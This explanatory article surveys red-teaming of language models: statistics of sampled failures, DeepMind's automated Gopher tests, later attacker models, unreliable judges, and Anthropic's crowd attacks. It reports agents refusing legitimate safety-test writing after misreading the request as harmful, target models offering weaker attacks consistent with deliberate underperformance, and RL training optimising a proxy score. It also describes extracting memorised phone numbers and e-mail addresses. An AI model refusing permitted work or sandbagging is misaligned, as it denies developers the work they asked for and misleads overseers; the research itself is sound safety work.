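# Red-teaming language models before deployment, and what small supervised studies miss

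## What red-teaming is, and what a small supervised study can show

Red-teaming a language model means deliberately searching for inputs or situations that make it behave harmfully, so that someone can fix or disclose the failures. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in text and continues it a small piece at a time. Testers may look for an insult, a leaked phone number, a dangerous dose of a medicine or help with building a weapon. Developers do much of this work before releasing a model to the public.

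To check whether a payroll program can ever pay someone twice, a programmer can find the lines that issue payments and reason about them. A language model's code is fairly short and has no comparable lines. It sets out a long series of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on billions of numbers, the parameters, which a training process adjusted against huge amounts of text. No single parameter stands for "give out a wrong dose". Researchers can trace some behaviours to groups of parameters, but nobody can yet work out from the parameters everything a model will get wrong, so people look for errors by trying the model out.

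Testing a model is harder than it sounds because a model usually gives different replies to the same prompt. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites an early measurement in which GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gave toxic continuations to between 4.3% and 6.1% of prompts, depending on the prompt's structure and the temperature.

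Each fixed input therefore has an *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour when the model's reply is sampled. If that chance is 2%, a tester who tries the input once will almost certainly see a good reply, and one who tries it ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing the harmful behaviour. If 1,000 users later send the same input, about 20 will get the harmful reply.

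There are also far too many possible inputs to test. A typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token messages. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those in any test set, and real conversations can run to thousands of tokens, with early turns changing the replies to later ones. *Coverage*, meaning how much of the range of possible inputs, users and harms a set of tests reaches, is therefore tiny in any literal sense, and what the tests find depends heavily on which inputs the testers pick.

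### From war games to chatbots

The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had a "red team" play the Soviet Union in its exercises, against a "blue team" for the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the idea, attacking an organisation's network as an intruder would and then reporting to the organisation how they got in. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues think this history led AI testers to picture the threat as a hostile person trying to break the system, and to pay less attention to harms to people who aren't attacking it. This is a serious gap for a chatbot, because someone in distress can get bad advice from it without trying to "jailbreak" it (get round its restrictions).

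The best-known official definition of red-teaming comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which described it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI, often done under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still quote the definition. It is very loose, leaving open which flaws testers should look for, who should do the testing, and what should happen to the results.

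In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) defined red-teaming from interviews with 28 people who were attacking chatbots in the winter of 2022–23, among them professors, a penetration tester and a worker at a cannabis farm. They concluded that it was a "limit-seeking, non-malicious, manual activity". But red-teaming can also be automated, and DeepMind researchers had already used one language model to write tests for another in 2022.

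*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines how much practice varies by comparing six publicly reported exercises and 104 research papers. The exercises covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisations ran a single round of tests, while others used early rounds to decide what to test next. One team looked for risks to national security, and others for anything "harmful". Crowd testers spent roughly 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the developers reported six to seven months of testing before release. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the bad behaviour they found, and none came with a full account of its costs.

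The research papers were just as mixed. People did the testing by hand in 20 of them and with help from AI in 42. In 14, an algorithm altered a prompt until the system failed, and in 28 the researchers targeted one weak part of the system. Most of the papers (69) dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with harms that Feffer and colleagues regard as unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data.

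They conclude that red-teaming is a useful umbrella term, but that offering it as the answer to every worry about safety "verges on security theater". That is a fair criticism of the term but a weaker one of the activity, since in all six cases the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seem to have missed. These six are cases that companies chose to talk about, so they may not be typical.

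### One exercise, step by step

Take a developer that is about to release a chatbot, and expects people to ask it about their medicines.

The team begins by choosing which harms to test for. Feffer and colleagues list questions for this stage, including which version of the model is being tested, what safeguards are already in place, and how much risk is acceptable. A vague criterion such as "responsible about health" undermines later work because nobody can test it. The team needs something as specific as "never recommends more than the maximum dose on the leaflet". In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that the field as a whole gets this wrong, and that researchers should test against clear product specifications and what real attackers might do before they turn to abstract ethical principles.

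Next, the testers write the inputs. Some are plain questions. Others imitate a user who is in a hurry and spells badly, or who mentions a kidney disease and asks about a dose twenty messages later. A few imitate someone who wants the dangerous answer and disguises the request. Testers can also reuse prompts from an existing collection, which is quicker, but their test then has the same gaps as the collection.

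The team sends each input to the *target model*, the model being tested, and stores the replies. Because the model samples its replies, the same input can produce different ones, and a single try can miss a failure. A careful team therefore sends each input more than once and records the settings it used.

A *judge* then decides which replies count as harmful. In large exercises the judge is usually a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or another language model; in small ones it is often a person. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compared four widely used collections of test prompts and found a different notion of harm behind each. One defined harm by people's preferences between replies, another by a fixed list of categories such as violence and self-harm. The same reply could therefore pass under one standard and fail under another. The usual summary of the judge's decisions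 is the *attack success rate*, the share of red-team attempts that produced a reply judged harmful. If 12 of 400 attempts got the chatbot to give a dangerous dose, the rate is 3%.

The developer then tries to fix what the testers found. It can train the model further on better replies, filter its inputs or outputs, rewrite its standing instructions, or hold back the release. Holding back the release seems to be rare, since none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined ended in that decision. They also found that developers often left out the details of their fixes, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the problem had gone away.

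Finally, the team tests again. The old 400 inputs show only whether the fix works on wordings the developer has already seen, so the retest also needs new ones. It needs harmless inputs too, to check whether the fix has made the model refuse them. Feffer and colleagues cite models whose safety training went so far that they declined to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

### Who does the testing, and the European duty

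Hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or volunteers, and language models all serve as red teams. Red-teamers who work for the developer have reasons not to recommend blocking its product, and outsiders usually have no power to block it. Still, in a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents from leading AI laboratories somewhat or strongly agreed that such laboratories should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

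Even in external testing, the developer may still judge the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which independent organisations chose their own methods, from qualitative red-teaming to automated tests. They gave the developer their analyses and raw data, and the developer's own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

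European Union law requires some of this testing. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. The Act sets the threshold at $10^{25}$ arithmetical operations in training, which costs tens of millions of euros according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. A code of practice sets out the detailed requirements for companies that sign it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists red-teaming among the forms of evaluation that satisfy the code, along with benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task.

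The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information and access to a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission also lists fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and the power to have a model withdrawn or recalled. The first formal requests for information went out in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that they covered independent external evaluation of models, among other subjects.

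### The small supervised study

Much of what people know about harmful chatbot behaviour comes from small studies. A *small supervised study* uses tens to hundreds of people or prompts. Researchers choose the material, watch the exchanges and can often step in. (The term is unrelated to "supervised learning", a way of training models.) Its opposite is *unattended testing*, in which software or a crowd, rather than a researcher, writes, watches and grades each exchange.

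"Supervised" covers three different jobs, and it pays to keep them apart.

Experts can apply their knowledge when they write the inputs. A pharmacist knows which two common drugs should never be taken together, and can build a question around them that a crowd worker would not think of. However, the study covers only what its writers had in mind.

In a supervised study, a researcher follows the exchanges as they happen. This may be ethically necessary with human participants, and it lets the researcher notice problems nobody had listed in advance. But one person can follow only so many conversations, and participants who know a researcher is reading along may write differently from someone alone with a phone at night.

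The judge grades the replies. A specialist catches plausible-sounding mistakes that a cheap classifier may well miss. But specialists are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, most of all about the contested harms that are common in the research literature.

A study can assign one of these jobs to humans and the others to software. When somebody claims that a test "had human oversight", it is useful to ask which job the humans did.

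A small study can prove that a failure exists, because one confirmed case is enough. A researcher who saw the failure happen can often say how it came about and how bad it was. Small studies also find common failures quickly. A problem that affects one in ten conversations will appear at least once in 30 random conversations about 96% of the time.

### Searching is not counting

Red-teaming is a search for failures. A good tester looks wherever failures seem likely and lists the ones they find. Estimating the *failure rate in use*, the share of real conversations in which the harmful behaviour occurs, is a different task and requires a sample that resembles ordinary use.

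A little notation shows how far apart the two can drift. Let $e(x)$ be the elicitation probability of an input $x$, where the input includes everything said so far in the conversation. Let $u(x)$ be the share of real use that consists of that input, and $r(x)$ the share of the red team's attempts that went into it. Then, to a first approximation:

$$\text{failure rate in use} = \sum_x u(x)\,e(x) \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \sum_x r(x)\,e(x)$$

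The model supplies the same $e(x)$ to both sums. Only the weights differ, and the testers pick theirs so as to find trouble.

A red team's attack success rate can overstate how often a model fails in use. If one odd style of request makes the model fail half the time, nothing else works, and the red team spends half of its attempts on that style, the attack success rate is 25%. If real users write that way once in 100,000 conversations, the failure rate in use is five in a million. The attack success rate can just as easily understate failures. If the model gives bad advice in 1% of long, rambling conversations about sleep, and such conversations make up a tenth of all use, it fails in 1,000 of every million conversations. If no tester ever held such a conversation, the attack success rate includes none of those failures.

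The older literature on red teams knew this. Feffer and colleagues quote a warning from it that red-teaming "is not an audit".

### What a clean result proves

Now take the result that developers like best: the researchers ran $n$ tests and saw no failures. How bad could the model still be?

Surgeons have faced the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* for doctors who had begun to report series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They reminded their readers of a formula that statisticians call the rule of three: if none of $n$ patients has the adverse event, and $n$ is above 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$.

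The derivation takes a few lines. If each test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $n$ come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Look for the value of $p$ at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of a clean run would have been below 5%.

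For 300 clean conversations, the bound is 1%. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1% would pass such a test about one time in twenty, and over a million conversations it would fail about 10,000 times. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but we can't distinguish these cases from the clean run alone.

By the same algebra, a tester needs about $3/0.0001$, or 30,000, conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once.

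| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million conversations at that bound | Chance that this many tests would reveal a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 95% |

A study of 300 conversations has a 3% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Some researchers try to address this by extrapolating from a small test to rarer failures. Measuring a difference in failure rates between two groups of people usually takes a larger sample than ruling out a high rate for everyone.

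All of this rests on assumptions that red-teaming breaks by design. One is that the tests are independent, but red-teamers build each attempt on the last and return to whatever worked. Feffer and colleagues describe testers short of time who kept probing the same area because harmful replies came easily there. If 300 prompts are 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and the wordings of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, then the effective $n$ is closer to 30 and the bound closer to 10%.

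The mix of inputs also has to match what real users would send. For the harms that the testers attacked, 300 clean attacks should be stronger evidence than 300 clean chats, provided that the attacks were harder than ordinary use. The attacks are no evidence about conversations on sleep, because nobody held any.

The bound also assumes that the judge catches every harmful reply. If it catches only half, the bound doubles, and 300 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of 2%.

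The rule of three would apply properly to a random sample of real conversations with the finished model, but no such conversations exist before release. A developer can use conversations with an earlier model instead, but then has to assume that people will use the new one in much the same way.

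## A language model that writes the tests: DeepMind, 2022

A tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a good chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000, and no panel of experts will write that many by hand. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), working mostly at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a language model to write half a million questions for a chatbot. Software also sent the questions and graded the replies. Earlier studies had relied on people to write the questions, spot the failures, or both.

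Their example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers, and Microsoft took it down within 16 hours. The company said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Perez and colleagues hoped that asking large numbers of questions would expose more of these oversights before the public did, though they called their method one tool among many.

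### Three models in a loop

The target was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. A hand-written passage at the start of every conversation turned it into a chatbot. Gopher also wrote the questions, using a different opening passage.

The judge was a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher. The researchers trained it further on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD), a dataset of conversations in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots into offensive replies. The judge estimated the probability that the latest remark in a conversation was offensive, and a reply that scored 0.5 or more counted as a failure.

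The loop ran each exchange without a researcher, but people still worked before and after it. Researchers decided which harms to look for, spent a few minutes on the opening passage for each new test, and read the results afterwards. People had also labeled the data used to train the judge.

### Four ways to write a question

The simplest method is zero-shot generation, in which the model writing the questions is given no examples. The researchers prompted it with the heading of a list of questions to ask someone, followed by the number 1, and let it continue the text. They cut each output off at the first question mark, threw out duplicates, and repeated this until they had 500,000 questions. Most were small talk about jobs, school, family, romance and hobbies.

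Stochastic few-shot generation adds five earlier questions to the list before the model continues it. The software draws them at random, giving more weight to questions whose replies were judged more likely to be offensive. If $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, the chance of drawing a question is proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$. A question that scored 1 is therefore $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn as one that scored 0.

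The researchers used supervised learning to train the question-writing model on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, so that it would write more questions like them. They made only one training pass over these questions, to keep the model's output varied.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes a question, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer. Training then makes high-scoring questions more likely. The reward was $R=-\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the judge's score, and it rises steeply as the judge becomes certain. It is 0.7 when $r$ is 0.5 and 4.6 when $r$ is 0.99.

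Left to itself, this kind of training tends to end with the model writing one successful question over and over. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let $p$ be the distribution of questions the model now writes, and $p_0$ the distribution before reinforcement learning began. Training then tries to maximise

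$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[R(x)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. If training found the exact optimum, each question would end up with a probability of

$$p(x)\;\propto\;p_0(x)\,e^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}R(x)}$$

Under the formula, a question whose reply always scores 0.99 becomes 1,000 times more likely relative to a question that scores 0 when $\alpha=0.4$, and about 46,000 times more likely when $\alpha=0.3$. Real training follows the formula only loosely, but the formula explains why a small cut in the penalty can change the questions so much.

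### Half a million questions and the word "invisible"

The zero-shot questions led to offensive replies 3.7% of the time, for a total of 18,444 failures. Few-shot generation raised the rate and kept roughly the same variety. Supervised learning achieved about the same rate as few-shot generation, but with less variety.

Reinforcement learning at $\alpha=0.3$ pushed the rate of offensive replies above 40%, but 78% of the trained model's questions contained the word "invisible". Gopher often gave a nasty answer, such as spying on people, when asked what it would do if it were invisible, so training led the model to ask this repeatedly.

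So the 40% mostly measures one weakness, found thousands of times. A person reading the questions would probably have noticed the repetition within the first twenty. A developer can use the figure to see how reliably that weakness appears, but the 3.7% run is much more useful for finding out what else is wrong with the chatbot.

The researchers compared the model's questions with the 2,598 conversation openers that people had written for BAD, taking the same number from each method. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, a score based on how many word sequences a question shares with the others. Questions from reinforcement learning at $\alpha=0.4$ matched the human ones in variety and in the share of replies that were offensive. Zero-shot questions were more varied than the human ones but drew a smaller share of offensive replies.

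The judge also rated 36% of the human questions as offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of those generated zero-shot and at most 19% of those generated with reinforcement learning. Of the 100 phrases in Gopher's replies that Perez and colleagues found most likely to lead to an "offensive" verdict, 37 did not occur in BAD.

This comparison somewhat favours the automated methods. The people who wrote the BAD questions were provoking other chatbots, while three of the four automated methods had learned from Gopher's replies. A collection of half a million questions will also contain phrases that a much smaller one lacks. The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that people who set out to provoke a chatbot write provocative questions and miss failures that follow innocent ones.

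The model writing the questions also didn't need to be as large as the target. A 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, one fortieth the target's size, drew offensive replies to 4.3% of its zero-shot questions.

Developers could see how to fix some of the failures. For example, Gopher repeatedly generated a joke about dyslexic people, and a search found the joke 546 times in its training text, where a developer could delete it.

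### Leaks, phone numbers and unequal treatment

After testing for offensive language, the researchers searched the same replies for text that Gopher had copied from its training data. They used a string search and counted a leak whenever a reply contained a run of 13 consecutive words that also occurred in the training text. They found 1,709 replies with such a run. In 821 of them, the run occurred exactly once in the training text, so a passage did not have to be common for Gopher to repeat it.

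The researchers then generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number. Of Gopher's replies, 3,206 contained one, and 479 of the 2,790 distinct numbers were in its training data. About 200 of those 479 were helplines, which Gopher sometimes gave in the wrong context, such as offering a suicide hotline to someone who had only asked whom to call. Others included real people's mobile numbers. The same method produced 749 e-mail addresses from the training data and one social security number that may have been real. It produced only one street address, apparently made up, and the researchers concluded that the risk of Gopher revealing real home addresses was low.

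To test for harm that builds up over a conversation, the team had the question-writing model play a user and talk to Gopher for up to 16 turns. They ran 4,000 conversations for each of several methods. When the simulated user tried to provoke it, Gopher's replies tended to get worse as the conversation went on, and an offensive reply made another more likely. Later agents talked to their targets for much longer.

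In the last test, the researchers looked for groups that drew more offensive replies from Gopher than others did. The question-writing model produced 10,000 group names and 100,000 question templates with a blank for the name. The researchers put the same templates to Gopher for different groups and compared the shares of offensive replies. Gopher's replies were favourable about Jains and Sufi Muslims and often offensive about white men. Perez and colleagues suspected that the cause was the opening passage used to make Gopher act as a chatbot, because the passage seemed to favour minorities whose values matched its own.

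No single reply could have revealed this, because showing unequal treatment requires comparing how often the same question gets a rude answer about different groups, and that takes many replies per group. The template also mattered a lot. The most innocuous templates drew offensive replies for about 4% of groups and the worst for 62%, so a study with five hand-picked questions could have found almost any rate, depending on which questions were picked.

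The automated method also produced some useless results, such as gnomes and people who like brunch in its list of groups. The researchers recommended using the method to find candidates, which a person would then review.

### Why take the researcher out?

The most obvious reason to have a language model write the tests is cost. A developer has to pay people for every conversation they write, while generating a question automatically takes a little computing time.

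Test questions written by a language model cost little, so testers can use a great many of them. Half a million questions have a 99.3% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 questions, provided that the question-writing model produces the kind of question that triggers it, which nobody can check in advance.

Red-teaming also has to be repeated, because developers change their models constantly and each change can bring back an old failure or cause a new one. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that manual red-teaming is hard to reproduce and to scale across model versions. Software can rerun the old questions overnight and write new ones.

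Perez and colleagues add that a developer has advantages over an outside attacker and should use them. The developer can send the model unlimited requests. It can also compare replies with the training text, so it can recognise leaked training data that an outsider would take for invention. Most importantly, it can test first and repair the model before release. But an attacker needs only one success, may go after a harm the developer didn't think of, and can also automate the search.

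I would not read this as a case against human testers, and neither did the researchers, who wanted to complement them.

### A biased writer and a biased judge

A language model writes what its training text makes likely, so some topics and some kinds of people hardly ever appear in its questions. Perez and colleagues addressed this partly by generating a very large number of questions. They also advised developers to examine small clusters of failures as well as large ones, because a failure that is rare in the tests may be common in use. They treated a clean result as evidence of low risk only on the kinds of question tested.

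DeepMind used Gopher both to write the test questions and to answer them. One question was about an organisation whose e-mail address Gopher had memorised, and a different model might not have generated that question. But the questions probably also left out subjects that Gopher knew little about.

The judge's errors are harder to see. On BAD's own conversations it agreed with the human labels 84.5% of the time. A made-up example shows what errors can do when real failures are rare. Suppose that 2% of replies are truly offensive, that the judge catches 85% of them, and that it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It will then flag

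$$0.02\times0.85+0.98\times0.02\approx3.7\%$$

of all replies, the same share as in the zero-shot run, and more than half of the flags will be false alarms.

Someone reading the flagged replies can catch the classifier's false alarms, but nobody reads the replies it passes, so the harmful ones among them go unnoticed. A classifier for offensive language will also pass a reply that politely recommends a dangerous dose of medicine.

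The team found a bias in its own classifier after a suspicious figure led someone to read the training data. When used to grade the questions as well as the replies, the classifier flagged too many questions. The human provocateur always spoke first in BAD, so the classifier had learned that the opening remark of a conversation is usually the offensive one. Putting "Hello" in front of each question cut the share of flagged questions by a factor of 3.5.

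### Why the questions narrow

The "invisible" problem has persisted since Gopher. *Stable-GFlowNet (2026)* attributes it to the training objective, since maximising the average reward gives no incentive to keep a second-best question. If one style of question works 50% of the time and another 40%, the best policy is to ask only the first. The paper proposes asking each question with a probability proportional to its reward, which would split the attempts between them about 56 to 44.

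Remedies of this kind may still not be enough. *Active Attacks (2025)* reports that earlier ones produced questions that were worded differently but still fell into a single category of harm. Its own method, which moves from easy attacks to harder ones, reached 6 of 11 categories.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how the range of attacks narrowed while an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava measured how much they differed in meaning. After 24 rounds of attacker training, the attacks in the three runs kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their original spread. Meanwhile, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

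A developer watching only the success rate would have seen steady progress. An early check on variety might also have missed the problem, because variety increased before it fell in two of the runs. The experiment was small, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming (2026)* adds that updating the defender delays the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it.

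Wei and colleagues made variety a condition of the search. Their system looks for the most serious failures using at most 1,000 prompts. The failures must meet a minimum level of diversity and cover a minimum share of six categories. They tested the system on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and then removed the conditions one at a time.

| Search by Wei and colleagues | Failures found | Categories reached | Diversity score |
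|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 47 | 6 of 6 | 0.81 |
| No diversity condition | 39 | 4 of 6 | 0.42 |
| No coverage condition | 44 | 2 of 6 | 0.78 |

Without the coverage condition, the system found almost as many failures, but they came from two categories, which the total alone would not show. Three human experts with the same number of queries found 12 failures in five categories. The gap is large, but it is based on small counts and essentially one target model.

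### Trained attackers and agents that refuse

The DeepMind question-writer learned to provoke one kind of harm. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) aimed to build one that could pursue any goal described in plain language. They had a large model turn each goal into specific examples and a marking scheme, then used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write the attacks.

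On the goals used in training, the success rate rose from 34% to 85%. On goals not used in training, it rose from 21% to 29%. Different judges scored the two sets, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the improvement seems to have been limited to goals similar to those used in training. Training did not make the attacks more varied. An extra reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse.

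Other systems automate the whole exercise. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent (a language model that plans and carries out a series of steps with software tools) built by the researchers' security company, Dreadnode. An operator enters a goal, and the agent chooses the attacks, runs them, grades the replies and writes the report. Dheekonda and colleagues say this cuts weeks of work to hours.

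In their demonstration, the agent ran 674 attacks in about three hours on Llama Scout, a Meta model from April 2025, with a success rate of 85%. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that a full assessment takes days, that the target was a mid-size model well behind the frontier, and that nobody has formally compared the agent with human experts.

Dheekonda also told Help Net Security that the agent sometimes refuses to work because the model running it mistakes the operator's request for a harmful one. Models with strong safety training decline to write tests about self-harm or weapons, which are among the subjects a developer most needs to test. Dreadnode avoided this problem by choosing a model that refuses less often, Kimi 2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and used it as both attacker and judge.

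The DeepMind team could use Gopher against itself partly because Gopher did not refuse to write attacks. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer (2026)* finds that this no longer works well. Current models are good at explaining why an attack on them failed, but when asked to propose a better one, they refuse or offer something weaker. The weaker proposals are consistent with deliberate underperformance, but the experiment did not measure intent. The best results came from having the target diagnose the failure and a different model propose the next attack.

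### The judge decides the score

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions (2026)* observes that people who red-team by hand alternate between attacking and judging. Automated systems mostly give these jobs to separate models and use the judge's scores to guide the search for attacks, so a mistake by the judge can skew later attacks.

Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless reply with probability $f$, and a tester tries the same request $N$ independent times and counts any flag as a success, the chance of a false success is $1-(1-f)^N$. With $f$ at 1% and 100 tries, the chance is 63%, even if every reply is harmless.

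*A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* tested for this effect using 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which relied on a very large number of tries, came last after a correction for false alarms. Using several judges helped little, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

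The coin-flip result is about difficult cases, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged. That left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right, so the result is weak evidence of a judge's accuracy over a whole test. The published counts of harmful and harmless replies also contradict the published percentages.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, avoided that filter. They took 1,040 replies that two Meta models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, gave to the same attack, and had each of eight judges assess all of them. One judge looked for refusal phrases, three were classifiers, and four were OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions. The first author also labelled every reply by hand and found 48 successful attacks.

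The eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the replies and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | Extra replies flagged | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | – | – | 4.6% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
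| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

A plausible overall success rate is weak evidence that a judge works. OpenAI Moderation's rate was within about one percentage point of the human's, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks that the human had marked as successful. It also flagged a similar number of replies that the human had passed, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs.

The choice of judge could reverse a comparison. By the human labels, the attack worked on 4.2% of Llama-2's replies and 5.0% of Llama-3's, which is no real difference. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look weaker, with rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look weaker, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%. Once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, the HarmBench gap could be due to chance, but a study that used only that judge might well have reported it.

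Judges disagree partly about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted, but 1.3% if only 5s did.

Researchers seldom state these choices. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They recommend that researchers state their definition, publish the judge's instructions and cutoff, and check the judge against a small sample labelled by people with relevant knowledge. Wan and colleagues' own labels came from one person, and human raters also disagree about harm.

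## Crowds of human testers since 2022

A developer who wants more varied questions than one language model produces can recruit many people instead. This testing is also unattended, but each person has their own idea of what to ask and what is harmful.

### 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models

In 2022, Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people in the United States (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Most of them worked through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website for small online jobs, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Paying the workers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Engineers' time and computing raised the total at least tenfold.

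Each worker wrote a short description of their plan, then chatted with an AI assistant and tried "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The researchers suggested some topics, but workers could choose their own. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. With two replies, an input that has a 2% chance of eliciting harmful behaviour in a single reply would elicit it in at least one about 4% of the time. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

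Anthropic also used the choices between replies to train a preference model, a program that scores how harmless a reply is. The company used this model to make some of the target models safer and to grade the attacks.

The twelve targets were models of four types, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters), and workers didn't know which one they were talking to.

| Type of model | What Anthropic did | Harmlessness scores as size increased |
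|---|---|---|
| Plain | Showed the model one example conversation | Flat |
| Prompted | Showed it 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Generated 16 replies from the prompted model and kept the two that scored as least harmful | Flat, and the hardest to attack overall |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trained the prompted model to write replies that score well | Harder to attack |

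The best-known result is the one for RLHF models, but it depends on the grader. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, according to the preference model's scores, and at 52 billion parameters they matched rejection sampling. The workers' own ratings showed no clear effect of size for any type of model. Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to maximise the preference model's score, so some of the improvement in that score would have appeared even if people had not found the replies less harmful. The rejection-sampling models tended to avoid harm by giving evasive replies, which are safe but not very useful.

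The results for the prompted models are better evidence of the value of human testers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, which used a fixed list of prompts, the 14 examples had made models noticeably less toxic, but they made no visible difference against people who could change their approach when something failed.

### How far the raters agreed

Workers counted about 35% of their own attacks as successes. To see whether anyone else would agree, the researchers had three reviewers grade 1,000 of the conversations, half with the largest prompted model and half with the largest RLHF model. They measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss's kappa:

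$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

$P$ is the share of pairs of raters who agree, and $P_e$ is the share who would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. On the five-point scale, the attacker and the three reviewers had a kappa of 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating.

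Suppose raters call 35% of attacks successful. Two raters would then agree by chance $0.35^2+0.65^2=54.5\%$ of the time. A kappa of 0.49 would mean that they agree on about 77% of conversations and disagree about whether the attack succeeded in nearly a quarter.

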